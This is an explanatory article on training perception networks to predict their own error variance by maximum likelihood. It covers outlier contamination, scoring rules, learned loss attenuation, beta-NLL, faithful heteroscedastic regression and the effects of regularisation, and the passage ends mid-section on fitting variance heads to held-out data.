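# Maximum likelihood uncertainty estimation in learned perception, and its robustness to outliers

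## What is maximum likelihood uncertainty estimation, and what counts as an outlier?

Maximum likelihood uncertainty estimation trains a neural network to predict a quantity together with the likely size of the prediction's error. The network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, usually a centre and a spread. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability density of the labels under those distributions. Researchers apply the method to depth maps, the corners of boxes around cars and pedestrians, and the motion of pixels between video frames. It needs only one network and one forward pass, which matters on a robot. However, the basic method doesn't account for wrong labels, and real training sets contain many of them.

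### A depth and its error bar

Monocular depth estimation predicts, from one colour image, how far away the surface at each pixel is. A single image doesn't determine these distances, so the network relies on cues such as perspective and texture, which sometimes fail. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) shows a road scene in which big trees around a bridge lead to wrong depths. A plain depth network might output 3.0 m for both a well-lit wall and a patch of shadow, which gives a robot's path-planning software no indication that one figure is much less reliable than the other.

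A variance head supplies the missing information. It is a second output beside the depth, so that each pixel gets a predicted value μ and a predicted variance σ². With y for the label, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) of one pixel is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi ,$$

and training minimises the average of L over all labelled pixels. The constant at the end has no effect on training. The squared-error term measures the residual, y − μ, against the predicted spread, and it shrinks as σ² grows. On its own it would push every variance towards infinity. The log term rises with σ² and prevents that.

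Training doesn't require variance labels, because the residual provides the signal for learning the variance. Suppose the network predicts 3.0 m and the label is 3.2 m, a residual r of 0.2 m. Write v for σ². The derivative of the loss with respect to v is (v − r²)/(2v²), which is negative when v is below r² and positive when it is above. For a single residual, the loss is therefore smallest when the variance equals the squared residual, here 0.04 m², which is a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Underestimating the standard deviation raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same factor. Halving it to 0.1 m raises the loss by 0.81, while doubling it to 0.4 m raises the loss by 0.32. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, found the same asymmetry when they assigned mock variances to the boxes from a real detector.

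A network cannot predict a separate variance for every pixel. The best variance it can predict for pixels it cannot distinguish is the average of their squared residuals. A single residual of 3 m contributes as much to that average as 900 residuals of 0.1 m.

The idea dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend added an auxiliary output unit to a small network and derived its training rule from this likelihood in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*. Kendall and Gal (2017) applied the idea to deep vision networks in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, with a depth and a variance at every pixel. Their networks output log σ² rather than σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids a division by zero. In their experiments, they replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution because they found that it usually worked better for vision.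 The Laplace NLL contains the absolute residual instead of the squared one.

Kendall and Gal also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and much of this literature uses their distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much data is collected, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model and shrinks with more data. The variance head is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal ran each image through the network 50 times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and measured how much the predictions varied. After training on Make3D, a set of laser-scanned scenes, the mean aleatoric variance on Make3D test images was 0.485 and the mean epistemic variance was 2.78. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes absent from training, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 but the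 aleatoric variance was 0.461, so the variance head's output did not indicate that the scenes had changed.

These numbers make the distinction look clearer than it is. When Kendall and Gal modelled only one kind of uncertainty, either kind ranked the pixels in much the same order, and they suspected that each partly compensates when the other is missing. Harakeh and Waslander choose not to separate the two and refer to predictive uncertainty instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that can be reduced.

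### What contaminates the data

The usual formal picture of outliers is a mixture. Most of the data come from the process that the model should describe, and a fraction η, the contamination rate, comes from somewhere else:

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-\eta)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \eta\, q(y \mid x).$$

Here p_in is the distribution of the inliers, and q can be any distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* (Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez, 2022), which benchmarks training losses on contaminated data, uses a version of this definition. It splits the training set into a clean part and an outlier part, with the outlier part making up less than a fraction η of the whole. The definition doesn't identify which points are outliers. In perception, the word "outlier" covers at least three different events, which call for different remedies.

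Wrong training labels are the most familiar kind of outlier. Depths in the indoor dataset NYUv2 come from a Kinect camera, and the raw depth images have holes where the sensor returned no reading. The cleaned version of the dataset fills these holes with a colourisation algorithm, so the depth there is interpolated, not measured. In training on the raw files, each hole becomes a label of zero depth, which is wrong by the whole distance to the surface.

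Errors in the boxes drawn around cars are more gradual. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, sees only the sides of a car that face it. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from KITTI, a driving dataset. One car reflected the laser only from its near side, which makes its length hard to determine, and another only from one corner. The annotator still has to draw a complete box. Feng and colleagues inferred the uncertainty of such boxes from the lidar points inside them, and found that it grew from the nearest corner to the farthest. No sharp line separates a noisy label from an outlier, so someone has to decide which errors belong to p_in. An error of 20 cm on a distant car is probably ordinary noise that a variance head ought to learn, whereas a box around the wrong object is not.

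Unusual test inputs are images unlike anything in the training set, such as a street scene given to a depth network trained only on rooms. They involve no wrong label, but the network may predict the wrong value or variance for them.

Finally, gross test measurements appear in the system that uses the predictions. Optical flow is the motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next. A pixel that is visible in one frame may be hidden behind a passing car in the next, so it has no counterpart to match, but a flow network still outputs a motion vector for it. A program that estimates the camera's movement from these vectors then receives a measurement that may be far off. This can happen even when the image is ordinary and the training labels are clean.

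### Two things a predicted variance could mean

A predicted variance can be meant to estimate either the inlier noise, which is the spread of the errors excluding outliers, or the total error, which is the spread of all errors in use, including gross ones. Authors use the same word for both, but a good estimate of one can be a very poor estimate of the other.

Nair and colleagues aim to estimate the inlier noise, so they want the predicted variance to be as close as possible to the variance of the clean labels. Nix and Weigend describe something nearer to the total error, because they train their variance output on the network's residuals, which contain the model's own mistakes as well as the noise in the system. Either choice can be right, depending on where the outliers come from.

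Suppose a wall stands 3.0 m from the camera, and 95% of the depth labels scatter around that distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The other 5% are sensor holes that the data file stores as 0 m, so their residuals are −3 m. The root mean square of all the residuals is √(0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 9), or about 0.68 m, but a depth network should output the inlier noise, 0.1 m, as its uncertainty. The estimate should ignore these outliers because the wall is never at 0 m, and the holes come from a fault in the camera that produced the labels, which the network does not share.

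Now take a door frame 3 m away, with a corridor wall behind it at 6 m. For pixels along the edge of the frame the network predicts 3 m, which is right to within 0.1 m for 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent belong to the corridor wall, and their residuals are +3 m. The squared residuals are the same as before, so the inlier noise is again 0.1 m and the total error again 0.68 m. This time the labels are correct and the predictions are wrong, and they will be wrong again at the next door frame. A robot that trusted a standard deviation of 0.1 m would meet an error of 30 standard deviations at one edge pixel in twenty. Edges like this are among the places where Kendall and Gal's networks predicted high aleatoric uncertainty, along with reflective surfaces and large depths, and they describe all of these as common failure modes of depth estimation. Here the outliers need to show up in the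 error estimate. (A single wide Gaussian is a clumsy way to do it, since 0.68 m describes neither group of pixels.)

If the network cannot tell from the image which pixels will be holes or edges, the size of the residuals will not distinguish the two cases. That requires knowing whether the process that produced the outliers will still operate when the system is in use. The answer can depend on the application. If the robot carries its own Kinect and steers by its readings, the holes will reappear as gross errors in its measurements at test time, and the steering software has to allow for them.

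### How to score an error estimate

The choice of target also affects testing. Nair and colleagues test their depth networks on labels without outliers, which is the right check for inlier noise. But a model that had learned to overlook the door frames would also score well on this test if someone had removed them from the test set.

The NLL is used both as a training loss and to score predictions on held-out data, where lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so on average no forecast scores better than the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the development of these rules into a principled approach to the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology. The NLL is sensitive to outliers because it squares the residual. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 m, one test label that is off by 3 m adds 450 to the total and raises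 the average over a thousand pixels by 0.45.

Nair and colleagues object that NLL values are not comparable between a Gaussian and a Laplace model, and use the interval score instead. The objection seems too strong. On the same labels in the same units the values are comparable, provided that nobody has dropped the constants from the formulas (as training code often does). The interval score is useful anyway, because it comes in metres and grows only linearly with the size of a miss. For a prediction interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

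$$S_\alpha = w + \frac{2d}{\alpha}, \qquad w = u - l, \qquad d = \max(0,\; l-y,\; y-u),$$

where w is the width of the interval and d is the distance by which the label y misses it, which is zero for a label inside. Lower is better, although some statisticians put a minus sign in front and count upwards. A 95 per cent interval has α = 0.05, so each metre by which the label misses the interval costs 40. (Nair and colleagues write that they fix α to 95 per cent; they mean the coverage.) For a Gaussian prediction of 3.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the interval runs from 2.80 to 3.20 m and is 0.39 m wide. A label of 3.1 m scores 0.39. A label 3 m away scores about 113, which is bad but far short of 450.

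Coverage is a simpler measure still. It is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, which can be compared with the nominal share. Nix and Weigend reported it in 1994 for a series of laser intensities. On the training data, 94.9 per cent of the errors were smaller than two predicted standard deviations, close to the 95.4 per cent expected under a Gaussian. On new data the share was 88.0 per cent, so errors larger than that were more than twice as common as expected.

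A single coverage figure can be misleading, however. If the edge pixels of the door frame are given their total error of 0.68 m as a standard deviation, the 95 per cent interval is ±1.33 m. This includes all the ordinary pixels and none of the corridor pixels, so coverage is exactly 95 per cent. But the 50 per cent interval, ±0.46 m, also covers 95 per cent of the pixels, when it should cover only half. Calibration error, a common summary, avoids this problem by comparing nominal and actual coverage at many levels.

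Ranking measures assess whether the pixels with large predicted uncertainty also have large errors. The standard tool is the sparsification plot, which shows how the mean error of the remaining pixels changes as those with the highest predicted uncertainty are removed step by step. The ideal curve comes from removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced the Area Under the Sparsification Error curve (AUSE), a score equal to the area between the actual and ideal curves. Other papers use Spearman's rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and absolute error.

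Both depend only on the order of the predicted uncertainties, so they cannot detect a uniform underestimate. For example, if a model's Gaussian error estimates are exactly right and every standard deviation is then divided by three, the sparsification procedure still removes the pixels in the same order.

| Measure | Correct standard deviations | All divided by three |
|---|---|---|
| AUSE and Spearman correlation | unchanged | unchanged |
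| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | 49% |
| Mean interval score, in true standard deviations | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Mean NLL | baseline | baseline + 2.9 |

*Bayesian Deep Basis Fitting for Depth Completion with Uncertainty* (2021) calls AUSE a relative measure and reports a calibration measure alongside it. Ranking scores remain popular, though. *U²Flow* (2026), an optical flow method, evaluates its uncertainty estimates with two of them, AUSE and Spearman's correlation.

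Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, show that the measures can disagree widely. They trained an ensemble of five networks with variance outputs on a noisy cosine curve, with a gap in the training inputs, and tested it across the gap. The ensemble's AUSE was 0.60, close to the 0.55 of the true distribution that generated the data, but its NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.59 for the true distribution. They recommend using AUSE instead of Spearman's correlation, and judge calibration error the most stable and interpretable of the four measures they compared.

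## What does a wrong label do to a Gaussian estimate of value and variance?

If a model fits one Gaussian to all its data, a large enough error in a single label can make the mean and variance arbitrarily wrong. Perception networks instead predict a separate variance for each input. This can protect the predicted value from some kinds of wrong label, but not all, and it also makes the network neglect hard examples that are correctly labelled.

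### One variance for all the data

With r for the residual and v for the variance, as before, the Gaussian NLL of one label has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{v-r^2}{2v^2}.$$

Training moves μ and v against these derivatives, so their sizes measure how hard one label pulls on each estimate. The pull on the mean is proportional to the residual, and the pull on the variance grows with the residual's square. Suppose v is 1, which suits ordinary residuals of about 1. A label that is off by 10 then pulls on the mean ten times as hard as a label that is off by 1. Its pull on the variance is 49.5, while the label that is off by 1 has no pull on the variance.

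The pulls cancel when μ is the average of the labels and v is the average of the squared residuals. Statisticians use two measures to describe how such estimates react to bad data. The influence function is the effect on an estimate of adding a tiny fraction of data at a given point, per unit of that fraction. For data added at y, it is

$$\text{IF}_{\text{mean}}(y) = y-\mu, \qquad \text{IF}_{\text{variance}}(y) = (y-\mu)^2 - v .$$

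The influence functions of the Gaussian mean and variance estimates both grow without limit as the label y moves away from the mean, but a robust estimate needs a bounded one. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of outliers that can drive an estimate to an arbitrarily wrong value. For an average, one label out of n is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the data set grows.

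In the worst case, even thousands of good labels on similar images do not protect a network's predictions from wrong ones. Ghosh and Jana (2026) prove this in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* for regression networks whose errors all share one scale. When the assumed noise has light tails, as a Gaussian does, maximum likelihood training has an unbounded influence function, and the breakdown point of the predictions tends to zero as the data set grows. With Gaussian noise, this training amounts to minimising the squared error and then estimating the noise level from the trained model, so an ordinary regression network without a variance output has the same weakness.

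Suppose 90% of the residuals in a sample follow a standard normal distribution and 10% are outliers, half at +10 and half at −10. The mean stays at zero because the outliers balance, but the variance rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 3.3 instead of 1. At that estimate, each outlier pulls the variance up nine times as hard as the average inlier pulls it down, and the pulls balance because there are nine inliers to every outlier. With the outliers at ±100, the standard deviation is about 32. One label in a thousand at a distance of 1,000 has the same effect, so a low contamination rate does not by itself protect the estimate. If all the outliers are at +10 instead, the mean moves to 1.0 and the standard deviation is 3.1.

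The optimiser is working correctly, because the wide Gaussian has the lowest loss of any Gaussian, even though it fits neither group of residuals, as with the door frame. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives a residual of 10 a probability density of about 10⁻²², which makes the NLL for that residual very large. The average loss over the sample, leaving out the constant, is 5.45 at a standard deviation of 1 and 1.69 at 3.3.

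### A variance for each input

Now let the variance depend on the input, and imagine at first that the network can give every training label its own variance. Each variance then settles at the squared residual, and putting that value back into the loss leaves

$$\min_v L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log r^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The squared residual has gone, and half its logarithm remains. The pull of this expression on the mean is 1/|r|, so a label that is off by 10 pulls a tenth as hard as a label that is off by 1, and a label that is off by 100 pulls a hundredth as hard. (The expression also falls to minus infinity as r approaches zero, so a network large enough to fit its labels exactly can drive the predicted variance towards zero.)

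Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation and compare it to "an intelligent robust regression function". They argue that it lets a network reduce the effect of erroneous labels. The argument is correct, but the variance head receives the image and not the label, so pixels that the network cannot tell apart share one weight of 1/v. Attenuation can lower the weight of the whole group, but it cannot single out the bad labels within it.

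Attenuation works at an occlusion edge, such as the outline of the door frame. A depth sensor sits slightly to one side of the colour camera, so near such an edge it may measure the wrong surface. Let one unit be 10 cm, and suppose the outliers in the contaminated sample are all edge pixels, with labels off by a metre in either direction. Because the edge is visible in the image, the network can learn a variance of 1 for ordinary pixels and 100 for edge pixels. An edge label then pulls on the mean with a strength of 10/100, or 0.1, compared with 1 for an ordinary label that is off by one unit. Under squared error, the edge label would pull with a strength of 10. All pixels share the same network weights, so a strong pull at the edges would disturb predictions elsewhere. The error estimates are also correct, at 10 cm for ordinary pixels and a metre at the edges.

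Suppose instead that the same 10% of labels are wrong because of random mistakes in a data file, which are equally likely at any pixel and leave no trace in the image. The best variance is then 10.9 everywhere. Every label, right or wrong, pulls on the predicted value 10.9 times less than under squared error, so a mistake of 10 still pulls ten times as hard as an ordinary residual of 1. If the wrong labels are all too high, the predicted value is too high by 1.0, as it was with a constant variance. The error estimate is about three times too large at every pixel.

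Most real contamination probably lies between these two cases. Suppose the true value is always zero, half the images are blurry, and every wrong label is too high by 10. In the blurry half, 19% of the labels are wrong, compared with 1% in the sharp half. A model with one shared mean and a separate variance for each half will weight a sharp image about nine times as heavily as a blurry one, and its estimate of the value will be off by 0.27. With equal weights, it would be off by 1.0.

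Attenuation also requires that the network can predict which labels are unreliable but not what their values will be. If a camera records a depth of zero on every glossy black surface, those labels are perfectly predictable, so the network can learn to predict zero there with a small variance.

Kendall and Gal's results on Make3D fit this account. Adding the variance output reduced the mean relative depth error from 0.167 to 0.149 but barely changed the root mean square error (3.92 before, 3.93 after), which depends mostly on the largest errors. Attenuation should improve most pixels but not the worst ones, though two averages aren't enough to establish that it did.

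### Hard examples with correct labels

A residual can be large because the label is noisy or because the network hasn't yet learned to predict it. The NLL treats both cases the same way.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a network trained on the Gaussian NLL can fit even a simple curve poorly. Their curve was y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but the same network trained on the NLL had not reached it after 10 million. They repeated the NLL training with different optimisers, and none brought the root mean square error below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

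They trace the failure through training. The network first learns roughly the best straight line through the sine wave, and its predicted variance grows to match the residuals. Errors above and below the line balance, so training does little to bend it. At some point the network begins to fit one part of the curve, and the variance there shrinks towards 0.0001 (0.01²). Elsewhere its prediction is still flat, which leaves a variance of about 0.08. Each point in the fitted region now has about 800 times the weight of a point elsewhere, so the network keeps refining what it already predicts well, and the rest of the curve gets almost no correction.

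Seitzer and colleagues also describe this as a sampling problem. The NLL's gradient for the mean is the same, up to a constant, as the squared-error gradient when each point's chance of being drawn is divided by its predicted variance. In the sine experiment, the effective chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from 10⁻³ under uniform sampling to 10⁻⁵, even though every label in that region was correct to within ordinary noise.

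The same thing happened with less artificial data. In a task called ObjectSlide, a network predicts how an object will move, given its current state and an agent's action. Training with the NLL produced very accurate predictions for easy cases and a long tail of cases with large errors and high predicted variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that this tail contained the most important examples in the data set, those with non-trivial physical interactions. On held-out data, the root mean square error was 0.0192 after training with the NLL and 0.0068 after training with squared error.

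Learned attenuation is an imperfect defence against outliers because a rare, surprising example may be a labelling mistake or what the network most needs to learn, and the residual is the same in both cases.

### Beta-NLL and the faithful loss

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, beta-NLL, multiplies the loss for each example by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor v^{\beta} \rfloor \left( \frac{r^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v \right).$$

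The half-brackets mean that training treats the factor inside as a constant and does not differentiate it. The factor changes only the size of each example's gradient, and the derivatives become

$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{v^{1-\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial v} = \frac{v-r^2}{2v^{2-\beta}}.$$

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1 the variance cancels out of the derivative with respect to the mean, leaving −r, the same as for half the squared error. This restores full weight to both hard examples and wrong labels. The table gives the pull on the mean when the network has correctly learned the typical size of the residual for each kind of input.

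| Typical residual | Predicted variance | Pull at β = 0 | Pull at β = 0.5 | Pull at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

At β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the pull is the same at every size, much as when training minimises the absolute error. In the example of blurry and sharp images, the estimated value is off by 0.27 at β = 0, by 0.57 at β = 0.5 and by 1.0 at β = 1. β makes no difference when labels are wrong at random and nothing in the image indicates which ones. All members of a group still share a weight, and the second derivative is still zero where the variance equals the average squared residual, so the estimated standard deviation of the contaminated sample remains 3.3.

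Beta-NLL successfully fitted the sine wave. On ObjectSlide, β = 0.5 gave an error of 0.0064, a third of the NLL's and slightly below that of squared error. It also gave the best log-likelihood of the five settings of β. On five of twelve small tabular data sets from the UCI repository, the NLL's error was statistically indistinguishable from the best method's. The same was true on seven data sets for β = 0.5, nine for β = 1 and all twelve for squared error.

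The gains were much smaller on the one perception task in the paper, depth prediction on NYUv2. Root mean square error was 0.3854 with the NLL, 0.3789 with β = 0.5 and 0.3776 with squared error, a spread of about 2%. The held-out log-likelihood fell from −4.52 with the NLL to −7.50 with β = 0.5, so the error estimates got worse. Seitzer and colleagues describe these results as similar to the others, which seems too favourable. A modern depth network trained on a large indoor data set may not get stuck the way a small network does on a sine wave.

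Setting β to 1 doesn't quite reproduce squared-error training. The value and the variance usually come from two small heads on top of a large shared network, and gradients from the variance head still alter the shared part. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) fixes this. It calls a model faithful if its predicted values are at least as accurate, on average, as those of the same network trained on squared error without the variance head. Its loss multiplies the gradient for the predicted value by the variance, which cancels the division by v, and blocks the variance head's gradient from reaching the shared layers. The proof of faithfulness is short because, from the same starting weights and random seed, every update to the part of the network that predicts the value is identical to the update under squared error.

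With wrong labels, the predicted value is exactly as robust as a least-squares estimate, with an unbounded influence function and a breakdown point of zero. The variance head fits the remaining squared residuals, so it outputs 3.3 for the contaminated sample, like the others.

An experiment by Stirn and colleagues shows this trade-off. They drew noisy points from the curve y = x sin x for x between 2.5 and 7.5 and added one isolated point on each side, at x = 0.5 and x = 9.5. The NLL model quickly raised its variance at x = 9.5 and never fitted that point. The faithful model fitted both isolated points, as did beta-NLL with β = 1, while β = 0.5 only partly solved the problem. Fitting them was correct here because the experimenters had placed both points exactly on the true curve. But nothing in the training data would reveal whether the label at x = 9.5 was correct or a typing error. If it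 had been an error, the faithful model would still have been pulled toward it, and the NLL model's large variance would have been the better answer.

The loss of accuracy from training with the NLL varied greatly across eleven UCI data sets, whose labels were scaled to unit variance. For *naval*, the root mean square error was 0.025 with squared error and 0.533 with the NLL. For *wine-red*, it was 0.769 with both. Stirn and colleagues count the faithful model as best or tied on all eleven sets, both for the accuracy of its values and for its log-likelihood. However, the log-likelihood count excludes any model whose values are significantly less accurate than those of the squared-error network. On the Boston housing data, the faithful model therefore counts as best or tied even though its log-likelihood was −17.4 and the NLL model's was −2.04. Anyone who cares mostly about the error estimate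 might choose a different model.

The two groups' results also disagree in places. On *yacht*, a data set of 308 examples, Stirn and colleagues found that β = 0.5 reduced the NLL's error from 0.657 to 0.023. Seitzer and colleagues, who did not rescale the labels in the same way, found that it increased the error from 1.22 to 2.35, with a wide spread between runs. Training details evidently matter a lot on data sets this small.

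Still, the faithful loss is convenient. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes a method of this kind as the only one that preserves the mean without additional tuning. An alternative from 2019 first trains the mean alone and then alternates between mean and variance, so the user has to choose how long the first phase lasts.

### When does attenuation improve accuracy?

By construction, a faithful model can never predict values more accurately than its squared-error counterpart. Stirn and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it matters on some of their own data. They predicted how effectively a gene-silencing system works from the RNA sequence it targets. On several of these data sets, models trained with beta-NLL at β = 0.5, which keeps some attenuation, had lower error than models trained with squared error, for example 0.272 against 0.279.

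The clearest recent evidence in favour of attenuation comes from outside perception. *Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) added a scale output to three forecasting networks and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. Accuracy improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and both exceptions came from one network on the German market. Average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. Two of the networks used beta-NLL with β = 0.5, and the third, which improved the most, used a Laplace likelihood with no such correction. The networks differ in too many other ways to attribute its larger improvement to the loss alone. Cataldo retuned the modified networks, which could have favoured them, but one of the three also improved on average with its original settings.

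Cataldo notes that this result conflicts with that of Stirn and colleagues, whose networks were much smaller and not used for forecasting, but leaves open when each result should hold. The analysis above suggests part of an answer. A network can often recognise a turbulent period in a market from recent prices without being able to predict the size and direction of the next jump. If so, electricity prices resemble the occlusion edge, and giving turbulent periods less weight lets the network learn the ordinary pattern better.

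Giving less weight to large residuals can hurt accuracy on rare examples. In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study data sets in which some label values are scarce, such as photographs of very old people in a collection for age estimation. These examples tend to have large residuals, and the pull of the NLL shrinks as 1/|r|, so the predictions with the largest errors are corrected least. Zhou and colleagues therefore reverse the weighting by multiplying the squared error by 1 + wσ, where σ is the predicted standard deviation and w is larger for rarer label values. They report the best results on two measures of accuracy for rare examples, on two sets of face photographs and one of protein variants. Their method also reshapes the network's internal features, so the new weighting may not account for all of the improvement.

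This weighting could be dangerous when labels are wrong. Even with w fixed at 1, a group of labels that are typically off by 10 pulls on the mean with a strength of 110, and a group that is off by 100 pulls with a strength of 10,100. The pull on the mean now grows quadratically with the error, as the pull on the variance did at the start. A gross labelling mistake also often produces a rare value, which raises w. The method makes sense only when there is good reason to believe the rare labels.

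Attenuation can also work poorly when labels are scarce. In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate properties of air pollution particles that are expensive to measure, so their networks start with few labelled examples. They warn that a network can then reduce the NLL by inflating the variance, which weakens the learning of the mean. They instead train the mean on squared error and let the variance head influence the shared layers at a tenth of full strength. They consider the faithful loss too strict because it blocks that influence completely, so the shared layers can't learn from the pattern of the noise. On their main simulated data set, they report a 9.6% better fit with 45.6% fewer labels than standard methods, but their method also includes a new rule for choosing which examples to label.

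The training loss cannot show why some examples have high variance, but comparison with a second network trained on squared error alone helps. In a robotic manipulation task, Seitzer and colleagues compared the weights that the NLL gave to examples with the weights implied by the residuals of such a network. The NLL gave almost no weight to some examples that the second network predicted reasonably well. Those examples were learnable, so their low weight was a mistake. Where both networks fail, someone has to inspect the labels. The comparison also needs clean test labels, because if the test set has the same systematic mistakes as the training set, a network that has learned to reproduce them will score better.

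## Why are the estimates overconfident if outliers widen them?

Trained networks often predict errors that are too small, sometimes several times too small. Yet a wrong label can inflate a fitted variance without limit, so a network trained on contaminated labels should predict errors that are too large. Some networks do, including certain object detectors.

Outliers should inflate the predicted variance if residuals on the training labels are as large as errors on new data. But a large network can fit its training labels almost exactly, including the wrong ones, and its predicted variance then shrinks towards zero. A milder overconfidence remains when the fit is not exact, because the same labels train both the predicted value and its variance. Separately, the Gaussian's thin tails make the largest errors look almost impossible even when the standard deviation is correct.

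### Fitting the training labels exactly

Once the network fits a label so closely that the residual r is practically zero, the derivative of the Gaussian NLL with respect to the variance v becomes 1/(2v). This is positive, so training lowers v, and it grows as v shrinks, from 0.5 at v = 1 to 50 at v = 0.01. Many networks output log v instead, and the derivative with respect to log v is ½ at every v. Log v then falls steadily rather than accelerating, but nothing in the loss stops it from falling.

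A network can become overconfident despite wrong labels if it is large enough to fit them too. Suppose an image has a true value of 0 but a label of 10, in a data set where ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. Early in training the network predicts about 0, and if the image is distinctive enough to get its own variance, that variance rises towards 100. Attenuation then reduces the label's pull on the predicted value to 0.1. As the prediction moves towards the label, the variance shrinks with the residual and the pull strengthens, reaching 10 at a residual of 0.1. By the end of training the network might predict 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a new image that closely resembles this one, the error would be 100 predicted standard deviations.

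Correctly labelled images suffer as well. The network reproduces their noise, so their residuals also vanish, while labels on new images still scatter with a standard deviation of 1. (None of the experiments below planted wrong labels. The account of the memorised outlier follows from the derivatives, and a direct test would be useful.)

### Regularisation has a narrow safe range

The standard defence against overfitting is regularisation, a penalty on complicated functions. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens when the value and the variance receive different amounts of it. They used one network for the value, with weights θ, and another for the inverse variance, with weights φ, and minimised

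$$\rho L + (1-\rho)\left[\gamma \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\lVert\varphi\rVert^2\right],$$

where L is the average NLL. At ρ = 1 this is pure maximum likelihood, and at ρ = 0 the labels have no influence. The other setting, γ, divides the penalty between the networks. At γ = 1 all of it falls on the predicted value, and the variance is free.

They trained networks across a grid of values for both settings, with six runs at each point, on simulated curves and four UCI data sets. They found five kinds of solution, which they arranged in a phase diagram like the ones used for ice, water and steam.

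| Penalties | Predicted value | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both very strong | constant | constant |
| Strong on the value | flat | broadly absorbs the residuals |
| Enough on the value, very weak on the variance | doesn't overfit | matches each training residual |
| Very weak on the value | passes through the labels | close to zero |
| Balanced | follows the trend | follows the noise |

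A network whose predictions pass through the labels is overconfident almost everywhere. One whose variance matches each training residual is overconfident where a label fell near the prediction and underconfident elsewhere. Some of the boundaries in the diagram are sharp, so a small change in the penalties can turn a flat prediction into a near-perfect fit to the training labels. Wong-Toi and colleagues found a similar diagram when they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their slopes, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

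They propose searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which should always cross the balanced region. The line is a sensible choice because, when the loss is divided by ρ, the penalty on the value falls from 98 at ρ = 0.01 to 0.0001 at ρ = 0.99, while the penalty on the variance stays between 0.01 and 0.99. With N values of each setting, the search takes N training runs instead of N².

The comparison with beta-NLL is less convincing. On a solar radiation variable from ClimSim, a large climate simulation data set, the line search gave a mean squared error of 0.29, against 0.49 for beta-NLL. On *yacht*, the figures were 0.01 and 340. Beta-NLL did very well on the same data in Stirn and colleagues' experiments, so the 340 probably comes from failed training runs. On the housing data, the model selected by the search had a squared error of 1.22, while predicting the average label everywhere would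 give about 1, so the model's predictions were probably flat.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, a later theoretical paper by the same group (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), proves that the likelihood loss has no finite minimum without regularisation, and that penalising only the value function or only the variance function doesn't help. If only the value is penalised, its smooth curve will still pass exactly through some label, where the variance can fall to zero and the loss to minus infinity. If only the variance is penalised, the value can pass through every label, and the penalty doesn't prevent the variance from being tiny everywhere, because such a variance is still smooth. The proof concerns infinitely flexible functions, and real networks are more limited, but Wong-Toi and colleagues argue that common measures such as weight decay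 may ease the collapse without removing its cause.

### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Another approach lets the network fit its training labels and estimates the variance from labels it wasn't trained on. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* trains a network on squared error, freezes it, and then fits small variance heads to held-out examples with the Gaussian NLL. Each head is a linear function of the features in one layer, and the final error estimate is an equally weighted mixture of the Gaussians from all the heads. Fitting the heads doesn't change the predicted values.

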